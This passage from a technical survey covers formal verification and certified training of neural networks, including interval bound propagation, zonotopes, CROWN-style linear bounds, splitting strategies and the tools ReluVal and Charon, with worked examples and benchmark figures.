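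Training has to raise the radius gradually, because a fresh network's intervals at the full radius are so wide that the optimisation becomes unstable. Gowal and colleagues start with radius 0, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and increase it slowly while lowering κ from 1 to 1/2, which shifts weight from accuracy to provable robustness. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes later refinements. Training now starts from unusually small random weights to keep the initial intervals from becoming too wide, and the radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. Several later papers had dropped the gradual change in κ. Restoring it, along with longer ramps and careful tuning, made plain IBP perform much better than its published results suggested.

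Gowal and colleagues raised the best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%, using an exact solver to check the trained networks. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, they reached a verified accuracy of 6.13% at radius 1/255. This is low, but random guessing among the thousand classes would be right only 0.1% of the time.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

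Training purely on tighter bounds, such as linear bound propagation or zonotopes, has consistently given worse results than training on plain intervals. This is surprising because a tighter bound is closer to the true worst case, so the network should use less of its capacity to remove slack. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and colleagues, 2021) examines why this happens.

Jovanović and colleagues' explanation concerns how each bound changes with the weights, which matters because gradient descent moves in small steps. An interval bound is built from sums, absolute values and maxima, so a small change in the weights never makes it jump. CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, can jump. When a ReLU's input range includes both signs, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by a straight line whose slope depends on the range, and a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and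 make the final bound jump. Zonotope bounds do not jump, but they proved highly sensitive to weight changes, even very early in training. Jovanović and colleagues measured these effects both on an ordinary network for handwritten digits and during certified training, which directly supports their explanation.

CROWN-IBP is a mixed method that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output. In the tuned comparison in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, it certified 60.94% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, against 55.99% for plain IBP. At 8/255 plain IBP was slightly ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%, and CROWN-IBP certified most when its training ended on almost pure interval bounds. Tighter bounds can therefore help when the radius is small, which fits the view that the trouble with them lies in the optimisation and not in the tightness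 itself. De Palma points to recent work that tries to remove this obstacle by smoothing the loss, which would make sense only if that view is right.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The best current methods no longer train on a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does no harm, because a separate verifier provides the proof after training. MTL-IBP adds the IBP loss, with a small weight α, to the loss on attacked images, with weight 1 − α. SABR runs IBP on a smaller box placed around an attacked image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on a 200-class image set. Reducing α raised both standard and certified accuracy up to a point, after which certified accuracy collapsed.

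The results below are for CIFAR-10 and, except for SortNet, for seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks. Each cell gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy.

| Method | Reported by | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, tuned | *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| SABR, tuned | *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
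| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP | Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% |
| SortNet (not ReLU) | Melis and colleagues | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

CC-Dist and AD-CERT are forms of distillation. They train a network partly to match the internal features or output probabilities of an adversarially trained one, and use interval bounds to keep the new network verifiable. The MTL-IBP networks come from the 2026 verification competition, whose organisers included them as a hard test for verifiers.

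At radius 2/255 the newer methods are about ten points ahead of plain IBP on both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255 they gain some standard accuracy but almost no certified accuracy. The best certified accuracy for a ReLU network, 35.84%, is less than four points above the 2018 result. The AD-CERT network withstands attacks on 36.69% of the images at this radius, so a better verifier could add at most 0.85 points. De Palma suspects a basic limitation of ReLU networks here. SortNet, which sorts groups of values instead of applying ReLU and cannot change its output faster than its input, certifies 40.39%.

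Verification is a larger obstacle at the small radius. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.58% of the test images, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version reaches 85.37% standard accuracy but only 60.28% certified accuracy, with 14.33% of the images undecided. The result depends more on a computationally intensive verifier as training moves further from pure IBP. An earlier MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with CROWN alone and 63.24% with a complete verifier.

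Published figures are also somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* did the same to keep its results comparable. When the tuning used held-out training images instead, the trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

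### What interval bounds can and cannot prove

Training finds networks whose interval bounds are tight enough to be useful. Two theorems that at first seem to contradict each other describe what such training could achieve.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that tight interval bounds are always possible in principle. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. A box can be a single point, so the network also approximates the function itself. Wang and colleagues extended the result to sigmoid, tanh and many other activations in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*. However, the known construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Wang and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory,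 that no efficient construction exists.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev then proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a consistent robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. A requirement is consistent if no input has to carry two labels. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of on the order of 1/α points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof at radius α.

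An example with three points shows how both can be true. Let the score be positive near 0 and negative near −2 and 2. Boxes of radius r around these points stay separate as long as r is below 1. For r = 0.9, take

g(x) = 1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 ReLU(−x − 0.9).

On [−0.9, 0.9] both neurons are off and IBP gives exactly 1. On [1.1, 2.9] it gives [−19, −1], and by symmetry it gives the same bounds on [−2.9, −1.1], so IBP proves all three claims. For r = 0.99 the claims are still true of g, whose lowest value on [−0.99, 0.99] is 0.1. But IBP's lower limit there is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, because it uses the maximum of 0.09 for both neurons at once, and no single x gives both.

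Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and the slopes of 10 with slopes of 100 gives a new network that handles r = 0.99 but fails at r = 0.999. Under the existence theorem, the network can be chosen to suit a given tolerance, whereas the impossibility theorem concerns a network that is already fixed, for which some requirement will be too tight.

No single ReLU network has interval bounds that work for every r below 1. As r approaches 1, the boxes come to meet at −1 and 1, so the bounds of such a network would have to be exact at both points. Tracing this back through the layers leads to a neuron in the first layer whose input, before the activation, is equal at −1 and 1 but different in between. This is impossible because that input is a straight-line function of x.

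The limit is thus a version of the touching case, in which the margin shrinks to zero as the boxes approach each other. It applies to a single pass of IBP over each box. In the example with r = 0.99, one cut at x = 0 leaves only one active neuron on each side, and IBP gives the exact range [0.1, 1] on each half.

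## What do tighter bounding methods keep that plain intervals lose?

Interval bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses track of how neurons depend on the same inputs (the dependency problem). Tighter methods keep some of this information as formulas in the inputs or in shared error terms.

Interval bounds can be loose even without an activation function. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them. Both y₁ and y₂ lie in [−2, 2], so intervals put the sum in [−4, 4]. Substituting the formulas first gives y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2].

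### Zonotopes are affine arithmetic

The affine arithmetic that raSAT uses on polynomials keeps such relations through shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. For the running example on [0, 2], x = 1 + ε₁. The first neuron's input is 1 + ε₁ and the second's is ε₁, so the pair traces a line segment as x varies, while two separate intervals would allow every point of a square. A zonotope is the set of points that such affine forms can reach, and the network verifiers DeepZ, PyRAT and CORA calculate with zonotopes.

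An affine layer multiplies and adds the coefficients, which loses nothing. A ReLU loses nothing either if the neuron has the same state over the whole box, because it then returns either 0 or its input. The slack comes from unstable neurons, whose input can be negative or positive within the box. If the input z of an unstable neuron lies between a < 0 and b > 0, DeepZ encloses the ReLU in a strip between two parallel lines:

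λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λa, where λ = b/(b − a).

The λz part keeps its error terms, and one new error term covers the height of the strip. raSAT's form AF2 treats ε₁² in much the same way.

In the running example the second neuron has a = −1 and b = 1, so λ = 1/2 and its output is v = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂. The first neuron is always on, with output u = 1 + ε₁. Then

f = u − v = 0.75 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂,

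which lies in [0, 1.5]. Intervals gave [−1, 2]. The improvement comes from the ε₁ in u, half of which cancels against v.

The slope of the strip determines how much cancels. A strip with slope 0 is the interval 0 ≤ v ≤ 1, and it gives [−1, 2] again. A strip with slope 1, z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z + 1, is twice as high as DeepZ's, but all of ε₁ cancels and the result is the exact range [0, 1]. The narrowest strip is therefore not always the best, because the best slope depends on what later layers do with the neuron. A method that works forwards from the input has to choose the slope before it reaches those layers.

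### Linear bound propagation, step by step

Linear bound propagation starts at the output and works backwards. Its best-known forms, CROWN and DeepPoly, also let the upper and lower lines have different slopes. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, say this is why CROWN and DeepPoly get better results than DeepZ. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used verifier.

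It begins with intermediate bounds, a range for the input of every ReLU. In the running example, x lies in [0, 2], so the first neuron is always on. The second neuron's input, x − 1, lies in [−1, 1], so that neuron is unstable. In deeper networks, interval bounds can supply these ranges with little computation. According to Li and colleagues, treating each hidden neuron as the output and running the whole procedure for it gives tighter ranges.

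The ranges used for hidden neurons greatly affect the output bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation across two graphics processors and used interval bounds for some hidden neurons to reduce communication. This moved the lower output bound by 5.64 on a four-layer network and by 792 on a six-layer one, compared with running on a single processor.

Next, two lines replace each unstable ReLU:

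αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the tightest possible because it joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line has a free slope, α. For the second neuron of the example, the two lines give α(x − 1) ≤ v ≤ x/2.

The method then substitutes these lines into the output, and the sign of each coefficient decides which line to use. Here f = x − v, so an upper limit on f needs the lower line for v, and a lower limit on f needs the upper line:

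x − x/2 ≤ f ≤ x − α(x − 1).

In a deeper network, the method multiplies the coefficients by the weights of the layer below, replaces the ReLUs there in the same way, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. It then evaluates the two linear functions over the box, choosing each input's upper or lower limit by the sign of its coefficient, as IBP does in an affine layer.

With α = 1, the upper function is x − (x − 1) = 1 and the lower one is x/2, which is at least 0. The resulting range, [0, 1], is exact. This proves "f is at most 1" on the whole box without splitting, whereas the raSAT loop with plain intervals never decides this touching case.

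| Enclosure of v = ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 2] | Computed range of f |
|---|---|
| Intervals: 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 | [−1, 2] |
| DeepZ's zonotope: (x − 1)/2 ≤ v ≤ x/2 | [0, 1.5] |
| Linear bounds with slope 1: x − 1 ≤ v ≤ x/2 | [0, 1] |

The same cancellation works on an earlier example where intervals failed, g(x) = 1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 ReLU(−x − 0.9) on [−0.99, 0.99]. Intervals gave a lower limit of −0.8. The upper lines for the two neurons are (x + 0.99)/22 and (0.99 − x)/22. Their sum is 0.09 for every x, so the lower limit is 1 − 10 × 0.09 = 0.1, the true minimum.

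### Optimising the free slope

With slope α, the upper limit on f in the running example is 2 − α, so the choice of slope can double the bound. DeepPoly's fixed rule, as Le and colleagues describe it, is to use slope 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between the lines smaller. On [0, 2] the two areas are equal. On the slightly smaller box [0, 1.9], the rule gives slope 0 and an upper limit of 1.9, while slope 1 would still give exactly 1.

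α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, improve them by gradient steps on the final bound and clip them to the range from 0 to 1. Every slope in that range gives a correct bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without affecting soundness. In the running example, the limit 2 − α falls steadily as α grows, so the steps push α up to 1, where the clipping stops it.

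The usual alternative is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that a standard solver can solve exactly. For each unstable ReLU, it uses both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, and the upper line, which together form a triangle. With the same intermediate bounds, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same answer as the linear program. But α-CROWN can also adjust slopes in the early layers to tighten the intermediate bounds, which the linear program has to hold fixed, so α-CROWN can produce a tighter final bound.

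Xu and colleagues measured how optimising the slopes of linear bounds affects verification time. On the easiest group of their CIFAR-10 problems, a verifier based on linear programs took 522 seconds on average. Linear bounds with fixed slopes, computed in large batches on a graphics processor, took 587 seconds because they were so loose that the search had to check far more cases. Optimising the slopes reduced the time to 94 seconds without batching and 12 seconds with it.

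### Splitting on neurons

If one pass does not settle the property, a verifier has to divide the problem. Activation splitting picks an unstable neuron and treats "on" (z ≥ 0) and "off" (z ≤ 0) as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so its slack disappears. Splitting all N unstable neurons gives at most 2ᴺ cases. In each one, the network is a linear function and the inputs satisfy a finite list of linear conditions, so a linear program can find the exact maximum. The search therefore ends after finitely many cases, even if the margin is zero.

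This works only if the bounds use the conditions. Suppose we split the second neuron of the running example. If it is on, f = x − (x − 1) = 1. If it is off, f = x, and the true maximum is 1 because the neuron is off only when x ≤ 1. Ordinary linear bound propagation leaves that condition out, so its upper bound is 2, the largest value of x on the box [0, 2].

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, puts the condition back with a multiplier. When the neuron is off, x − 1 is at most 0, so for every β ≥ 0

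f = x ≤ x − β(x − 1).

Setting β = 0 gives a limit of 2, as before, and setting β = 1 lowers it to 1, which proves the property. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a correct bound, and gradient steps improve the bound. Wang and colleagues proved that, when the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program that includes the split conditions.

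The multipliers also deal with impossible cases. On the wider box [−1, 2], both neurons are unstable, which makes four cases. One of them has the first neuron off and the second on, which would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 at once. The formula for this case is f = 1 − x, which equals 2 at x = −1. A method that ignores the conditions therefore reports a possible violation in a case that contains no inputs, and no neuron is left to split. Xu and colleagues proved, with a similar example, that activation splitting with plain linear bounds is incomplete for this reason, and they called a linear program solver when the search got stuck. With multipliers, the upper limit becomes

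1 − x + β₁(x − 1) − β₂x,

and choosing β₁ = β₂ + 1 reduces it to −β₂. This falls without end as β₂ grows, which can happen only if the case is empty.

The completeness proof assumes the best multipliers, but gradient steps may only get close to them. In the off case above, the limit is 2 − β for β below 1 and β for β above 1, so steps of a fixed length can jump back and forth across the lowest point, β = 1, without landing on it. A property with a positive margin can still be proved this way, but a touching case may not be. The slope α did not have this problem because its best value was at the end of the permitted range.

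Plain intervals gain much less from activation splitting. When the second neuron is on, the computed range of f is still [0, 2] even if the method shrinks the box to [1, 2], where f always equals 1. Every neuron's state is then fixed, so no neurons are left to split. Intervals lose information even on linear functions, and only narrower boxes reduce that loss.

Multipliers let verifiers compute a very large number of fast bounds instead of solving a few slow linear programs. Wang and colleagues list results for 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. A verifier based on linear programs went through about 1,000 cases per property in 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN went through about 208,000 cases per property in 118 seconds and timed out on 3%.

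### Splitting boxes or neurons

The work needed for activation splitting depends on the number of unstable neurons, and the work needed for box splitting depends on the number of inputs. Cutting each of n input ranges into k pieces gives kⁿ boxes. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, so eight pieces per input give 32,768 boxes, while its 300 neurons, if all were unstable, would give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Images have too many inputs for box splitting, but activation splitting can still be practical if a small input radius leaves few neurons unstable. Both counts are worst cases, because a verifier stops splitting a part once its bounds show whether the property holds there.

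The two kinds of splitting overlap, since a smaller box also fixes the state of more neurons. In the running example, cutting the box at x = 1 has the same effect as splitting the second neuron. Linear bounds have no slack on a box where every neuron is stable, whatever the box's width, so only boxes in which some neuron switches need further work. Interval bounds have slack on every box unless the dependency problem is absent.

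For control problems with few inputs, Li and colleagues split boxes in a procedure that closely resembles the raSAT loop. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, computes linear bounds on the whole box, then splits the box and repeats the search and the bounds on each part. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Given the linear bound a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c, the procedure cuts the box along the input with the largest |aᵢ| times the width of its range. raSAT's sensitivity is the same measure applied to affine forms, since the coefficient on an input's error term is half of that product.

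### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

The lines for a ReLU depend only on that neuron's own input, and this causes a loss that no choice of slopes can repair. Take the inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 again, and let

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Linear bounds keep track of how neurons depend on the same inputs, which plain intervals lose. Consider the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Its true maximum is 2. Intervals give 4 because they bound each neuron separately by 2, although the two neurons can't both reach 2 at the same input. Linear bounds give 3 because the neurons' upper lines, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, add up to x₁ + 2. This bound is still loose because the lines allow 1.5 for each neuron at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where each neuron's actual value is 1.

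Salman and colleagues call this the convex relaxation barrier. They showed that a large family of methods can do no better than using the best possible convex enclosure of each activation as a function of its own input, which for a ReLU is the triangle described above. This family includes several methods that start from the dual form of the problem and appear to avoid the relaxation. α-CROWN can't pass the barrier either. It beats linear programs that use quickly computed intermediate bounds, but it can't beat one that also computes every intermediate bound with a linear program.

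To see how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds in this family for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. These bounds certified only slightly larger radii than an existing fast method. The smallest radius at which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. Weak attacks could explain some of that gap, but the best relaxation also certified a much smaller share of images than an exact solver did.

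*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It bounds each ReLU as a function of all its inputs rather than only their weighted sum. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. Likewise, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives exactly 2.

Multi-neuron constraints instead limit several neurons together. For h, one can check the four on/off combinations of its two neurons separately. If both are on, their outputs sum to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If both are off, the sum is 0. The sum therefore never exceeds 2, and a linear program can use this constraint alongside the triangles.

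The number of combinations doubles with each neuron in the group. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore choose only two or three neurons from a single layer, using the kind of score that verifiers use to pick a neuron for splitting. For a group of d neurons they generate 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 constraints of each type, which is 4 for two neurons and 20 for three. Their worked example aims to prove that the output is never negative. DeepPoly bounds the output by [−0.15, 40.1], which is too loose to prove this. Adding eight constraints on two neurons tightens the bounds to [0.1, 26.1], which proves it.

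Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, and ran it on 344 robustness questions with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly bounds at the start, 301 with constraints on the selected neurons, and only 94 with constraints on groups of neurons throughout the network. The last variant is their own, so other multi-neuron tools may do better. On one network that variant was the best of the three, solving all 36 questions against 29 for the selective method.

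*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) establishes a "universal convex barrier", meaning that multi-neuron relaxations remain incomplete regardless of the resources used, even with larger groups of neurons. Rewriting the network as an equivalent one or dividing the problem into convex pieces can make them complete. The nested form of the running example shows the effect of rewriting, since even intervals give exact bounds for it.

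Splitting is such a division, and fast splitting has done better than elaborate relaxations. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN, stopped early, with PRIMA, then a leading multi-neuron method, on 1,000 images per network. The last column gives the share of images that withstood an attack, which is the most any verifier could verify.

| Network | CROWN/DeepPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splitting | Withstood attack |
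|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Digits, large | 71.1% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 35.9% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |

β-CROWN was also faster than PRIMA on all four networks. On the large CIFAR-10 network, it took 15 seconds per image against 176, although the two ran on different hardware.

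### Cutting planes learned during the search

Current verifiers combine both ideas by turning finished cases into constraints on several neurons. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes how this works in α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN. Each unstable neuron has a variable r that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and that can take values in between in the relaxed problem. If the search proves that no counterexample exists with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, the verifier adds the constraint r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0. Of the four on/off combinations, only r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0 violates this constraint, so adding it removes that combination from every other part of the search. Such constraints are called cutting planes, or cuts. Marabou derives similar cuts from its proofs, keeping only the decisions that caused the contradiction.

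Davis and Wu also gather such facts before the search begins. They set each unstable neuron on and then off, quickly recompute the bounds, and record which other neurons this forces on or off. For the running example on [−1, 2], setting the second neuron on would show that the first must be on too, which rules out the impossible case. They also use these facts to shorten cuts, since a cut with fewer neurons applies to more cases.

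On each of four image benchmarks, this let α,β-CROWN prove one to four more properties. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the average number of cases fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but proofs rose only from 95 to 97. The gain was larger in Marabou, which ran out of time on 15 ACAS Xu questions instead of 40. On a set of language networks, Marabou proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples. Davis and Wu put the drop in counterexamples down to chance, because the new facts change the order in which the search visits the cases, and it can reach the case containing a counterexample too late.

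## Which guarantees carry over from polynomial constraints to neural networks?

The proof of the raSAT theorem uses only the facts that polynomials are continuous and that interval bounds on them tighten as boxes shrink. Both facts also hold for ReLU networks, so the loop of bounding, testing and splitting keeps its guarantees there. Its verdicts are correct, it finds a counterexample if the violating set contains a small box, and it proves every property that holds with a positive margin. In general it cannot decide touching cases, where the output reaches the threshold without crossing it, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

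### The theorem's conditions, one at a time

Soundness carries over to neural networks because it requires only that the computed ranges contain every true output and that the test points are actual inputs. Interval arithmetic provides such ranges for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and even for functions with jumps.

To and Ogawa require strict inequalities on open boxes, so that splitting a box can't remove every solution. If any solution exists, there is one with rational coordinates, which a computer can test exactly. Both facts follow from continuity alone, so they also hold for continuous neural networks. A ReLU network with rational weights maps rational inputs to rational outputs, so exact tests remain possible.

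Finding a counterexample requires only that the network is continuous and that the computed bounds tighten as boxes shrink. If the output at some input exceeds the limit, the computed lower bound on a small enough box around that input exceeds it too.

The argument can fail when a query counts equality as a violation, as the ACAS Xu rule and many other network queries do. The tent function t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/3) on [0, 1] rises to 1/3 at x = 1/3 and then falls, so the query t(x) ≥ 1/3 has exactly one solution. Repeated halving of [0, 1] never produces 1/3 as a midpoint or an edge, so the loop never tests the solution and can never discard the box around it. Polynomials with a single highest point cause the same problem.

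The proof that the loop eventually returns unsat uses the same two facts on a bounded box, so it applies to every network property that holds with a positive margin.

Only the convergence of the bounds depends on the activation function. If the activation's slope is at most 1, as with ReLU, the norm bound from interval bound propagation applies, and the width of the output range shrinks to zero as the box shrinks. The other conditions, fair splitting and a small enough threshold, concern the box-splitting loop rather than the function being verified.

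### Activations that jump

A step activation outputs 1 when its input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Binarised networks use a similar function with the outputs −1 and 1. Suppose two step neurons both receive 3x − 1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, so the property "the output is at most 0.5" holds with a margin of 0.5. But on any box with 1/3 strictly inside it, interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1] and their difference the range [−1, 1]. Repeatedly halving [0, 1] always leaves such a box, however small, so the loop never proves the property.

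Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, state two conditions for activations. A smaller input range must never give a wider output range, and the output range must narrow at least in proportion to the input range. A step function meets the first condition but fails the second at its jump. Box splitting therefore fails for step functions, but activation splitting still works in principle, because the output is constant once every neuron's state is fixed.

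| What the loop needs | Polynomials | ReLU networks | Step networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contain every true output | yes | yes | yes |
| Room around every strict violation | yes | yes | no |
| Bounds that tighten as boxes shrink | yes | yes | no |

### How many boxes a proof can take

The theorem gives no running time, but a simple estimate is possible. Let m be the margin. Suppose that on any box of width w, the computed upper bound exceeds the true maximum by at most C × w. With w = m/C the error is at most m, so the computed bound stays within the limit and proves the property on that box. A region with side s needs sC/m pieces along each input. With d inputs, that makes

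(s × C / m)^d boxes.

For the running example and the property "f is at most 1.25", this is 16^d. The side is 2, the margin is 0.25, and C = 2 because the norms of the two layers are 1 and 2.

| Inputs | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 1,048,576 |
| 784 (a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels) | about 10^944 |

The loop finished the running example with 5 boxes instead of 16. The bounds there have a surplus of w rather than 2w, and none on the half where the second neuron is off.

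In a deep network the constant C is often the bigger problem. If C reaches a million, as it can after six layers, a network with five inputs needs eight million pieces per input, which makes more than 10^34 boxes. Plain intervals can therefore be impractical even when the network has few inputs.

The margin affects the number of boxes less when the worst output occurs at a single point and the function decreases from there at a steady rate. Boxes farther from this peak can be larger because the gap to the limit is larger there. Halving the margin then adds roughly one layer of small boxes around the peak instead of multiplying the whole count by 2^d. On a plateau, such as the stretch from 1 to 2 in the running example, every box has to be small.

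### ReluVal

Wang and colleagues applied this loop to neural networks in a tool called ReluVal. It bounds the output over a box, tests the midpoint if the bounds are inconclusive, and then bisects the box. They proved that if each input range is cut into N equal pieces, the computed output range is too wide by at most 2L × width / N, counting both ends. Here width is that of the input range, and L limits the factor by which the interval bounds can widen it. Their formula for the refined range combines only N boxes, which cover the region only if there is a single input. With d inputs, covering the region takes N^d boxes, so halving the error bound multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d.

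To reduce L, ReluVal carries a linear formula in the inputs for each neuron as far through the network as it can. In Wang and colleagues' example, a small network computes a steering angle from a distance x in [4, 6] and an approach angle y in [1, 5], and the output must not exceed 20. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Plain intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]. Splitting the range of y in half and combining the two results gives [2, 20], which just meets the limit. Subtracting the formulas gives x + 2y, which has the range [6, 16], so no split is needed.

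ReluVal usually replaces an unstable neuron's formula with a numeric range that starts at 0, so on [0, 2] the running example gets the same bounds as with plain intervals, [−1, 2]. One cut at x = 1 makes both neurons stable in each half, and ReluVal then proves even the touching property "f is at most 1". On [0, 1.9] no bisection ever lands on 1, so one box always straddles the switching point. In such cases it helps that ReluVal also bounds the slope of the output. If the output never falls as an input increases, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's range. The slope of f is never negative, so f(1.9) = 1 proves the property.

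On 15 ACAS Xu properties, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but the gain varied widely. Reluplex ran for more than five days without settling whether the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit when the intruder is distant and slow, which ReluVal proved in about four hours. For the rule about an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex took 9.7 hours and ReluVal took 5.3. On a third property, they took 34 and 33 hours.

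Most of the speed came from the tighter bounds given by symbolic formulas, which cut the running time by 99.99% compared with plain intervals and the same splitting. ReluVal also found more violations than a strong gradient attack. On 40 ACAS Xu questions with counterexamples, ReluVal found all 40, while the attack found 24 using 50 random starting points per question. An attack can miss a small violating region, but splitting eventually reaches every part of a five-dimensional box.

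ReluVal can also map where a property fails. For one ACAS Xu network, Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs and varied only the distance, from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal cut this range into 262,144 pieces and found that all violations lie beyond 6,402 feet.

Images are much harder to verify. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel value could change by at most 1, and 721 when it could change by 2. The share dropped quickly towards zero as the allowed change grew to 5. With so many inputs, splitting boxes helps little, so the proof depends almost entirely on how tight the bounds are.

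### Charon

In *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues replaced the midpoint test with a search. Their tool, Charon, follows gradients to the point x* in the box with the smallest lead it can find for the correct class. If that lead is zero or negative, x* is a counterexample. Otherwise Charon tries to prove the property with intervals or zonotopes, and if that fails it splits the box, often near x*. A policy trained on only 12 ACAS Xu properties chooses between intervals and zonotopes and decides where to split.

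In this form Charon may run forever, because gradient search can miss the lowest point even in a tiny box. To guarantee termination, Anderson and colleagues made Charon stop as soon as it finds a point where the lead is at most δ, a small positive number chosen in advance. They prove termination assuming that every split shrinks the box's diameter by at least a fixed factor, and that the diameter of the computed output set is at most a constant K times the box's diameter.

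Once a box is so small that 2K times its diameter is at most δ, Charon either returns x* or proves that the property holds on the box. It returns x* if the lead there is at most δ. If the lead is larger, it can't fall by more than δ anywhere in the computed output set, so it stays positive and the property holds. This argument works for any point of the box, so the gradient search only makes the tool faster.

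Anderson and colleagues call the resulting method, Charon, sound and δ-complete. If Charon returns "verified", the property holds. Otherwise it returns a point that violates the property or comes within δ of violating it. In the touching case it therefore returns a near-violation, and it may do the same for a true property whose margin is below δ. The box count above applies with δ in place of the margin.

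To satisfy the assumption about splitting, the policy has to keep returning to the long sides of a box, because cutting a short side hardly changes the diameter of a long, thin box. This is close to what To and Ogawa mean by fair splitting, and it is stricter than the condition given by Anderson and colleagues, who say that any cut away from the edge is enough. With 784 inputs, halving every side of a cube takes 784 successive cuts, and a full search tree of that depth has 2^784 boxes.

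On 602 robustness problems for digit and CIFAR-10 networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

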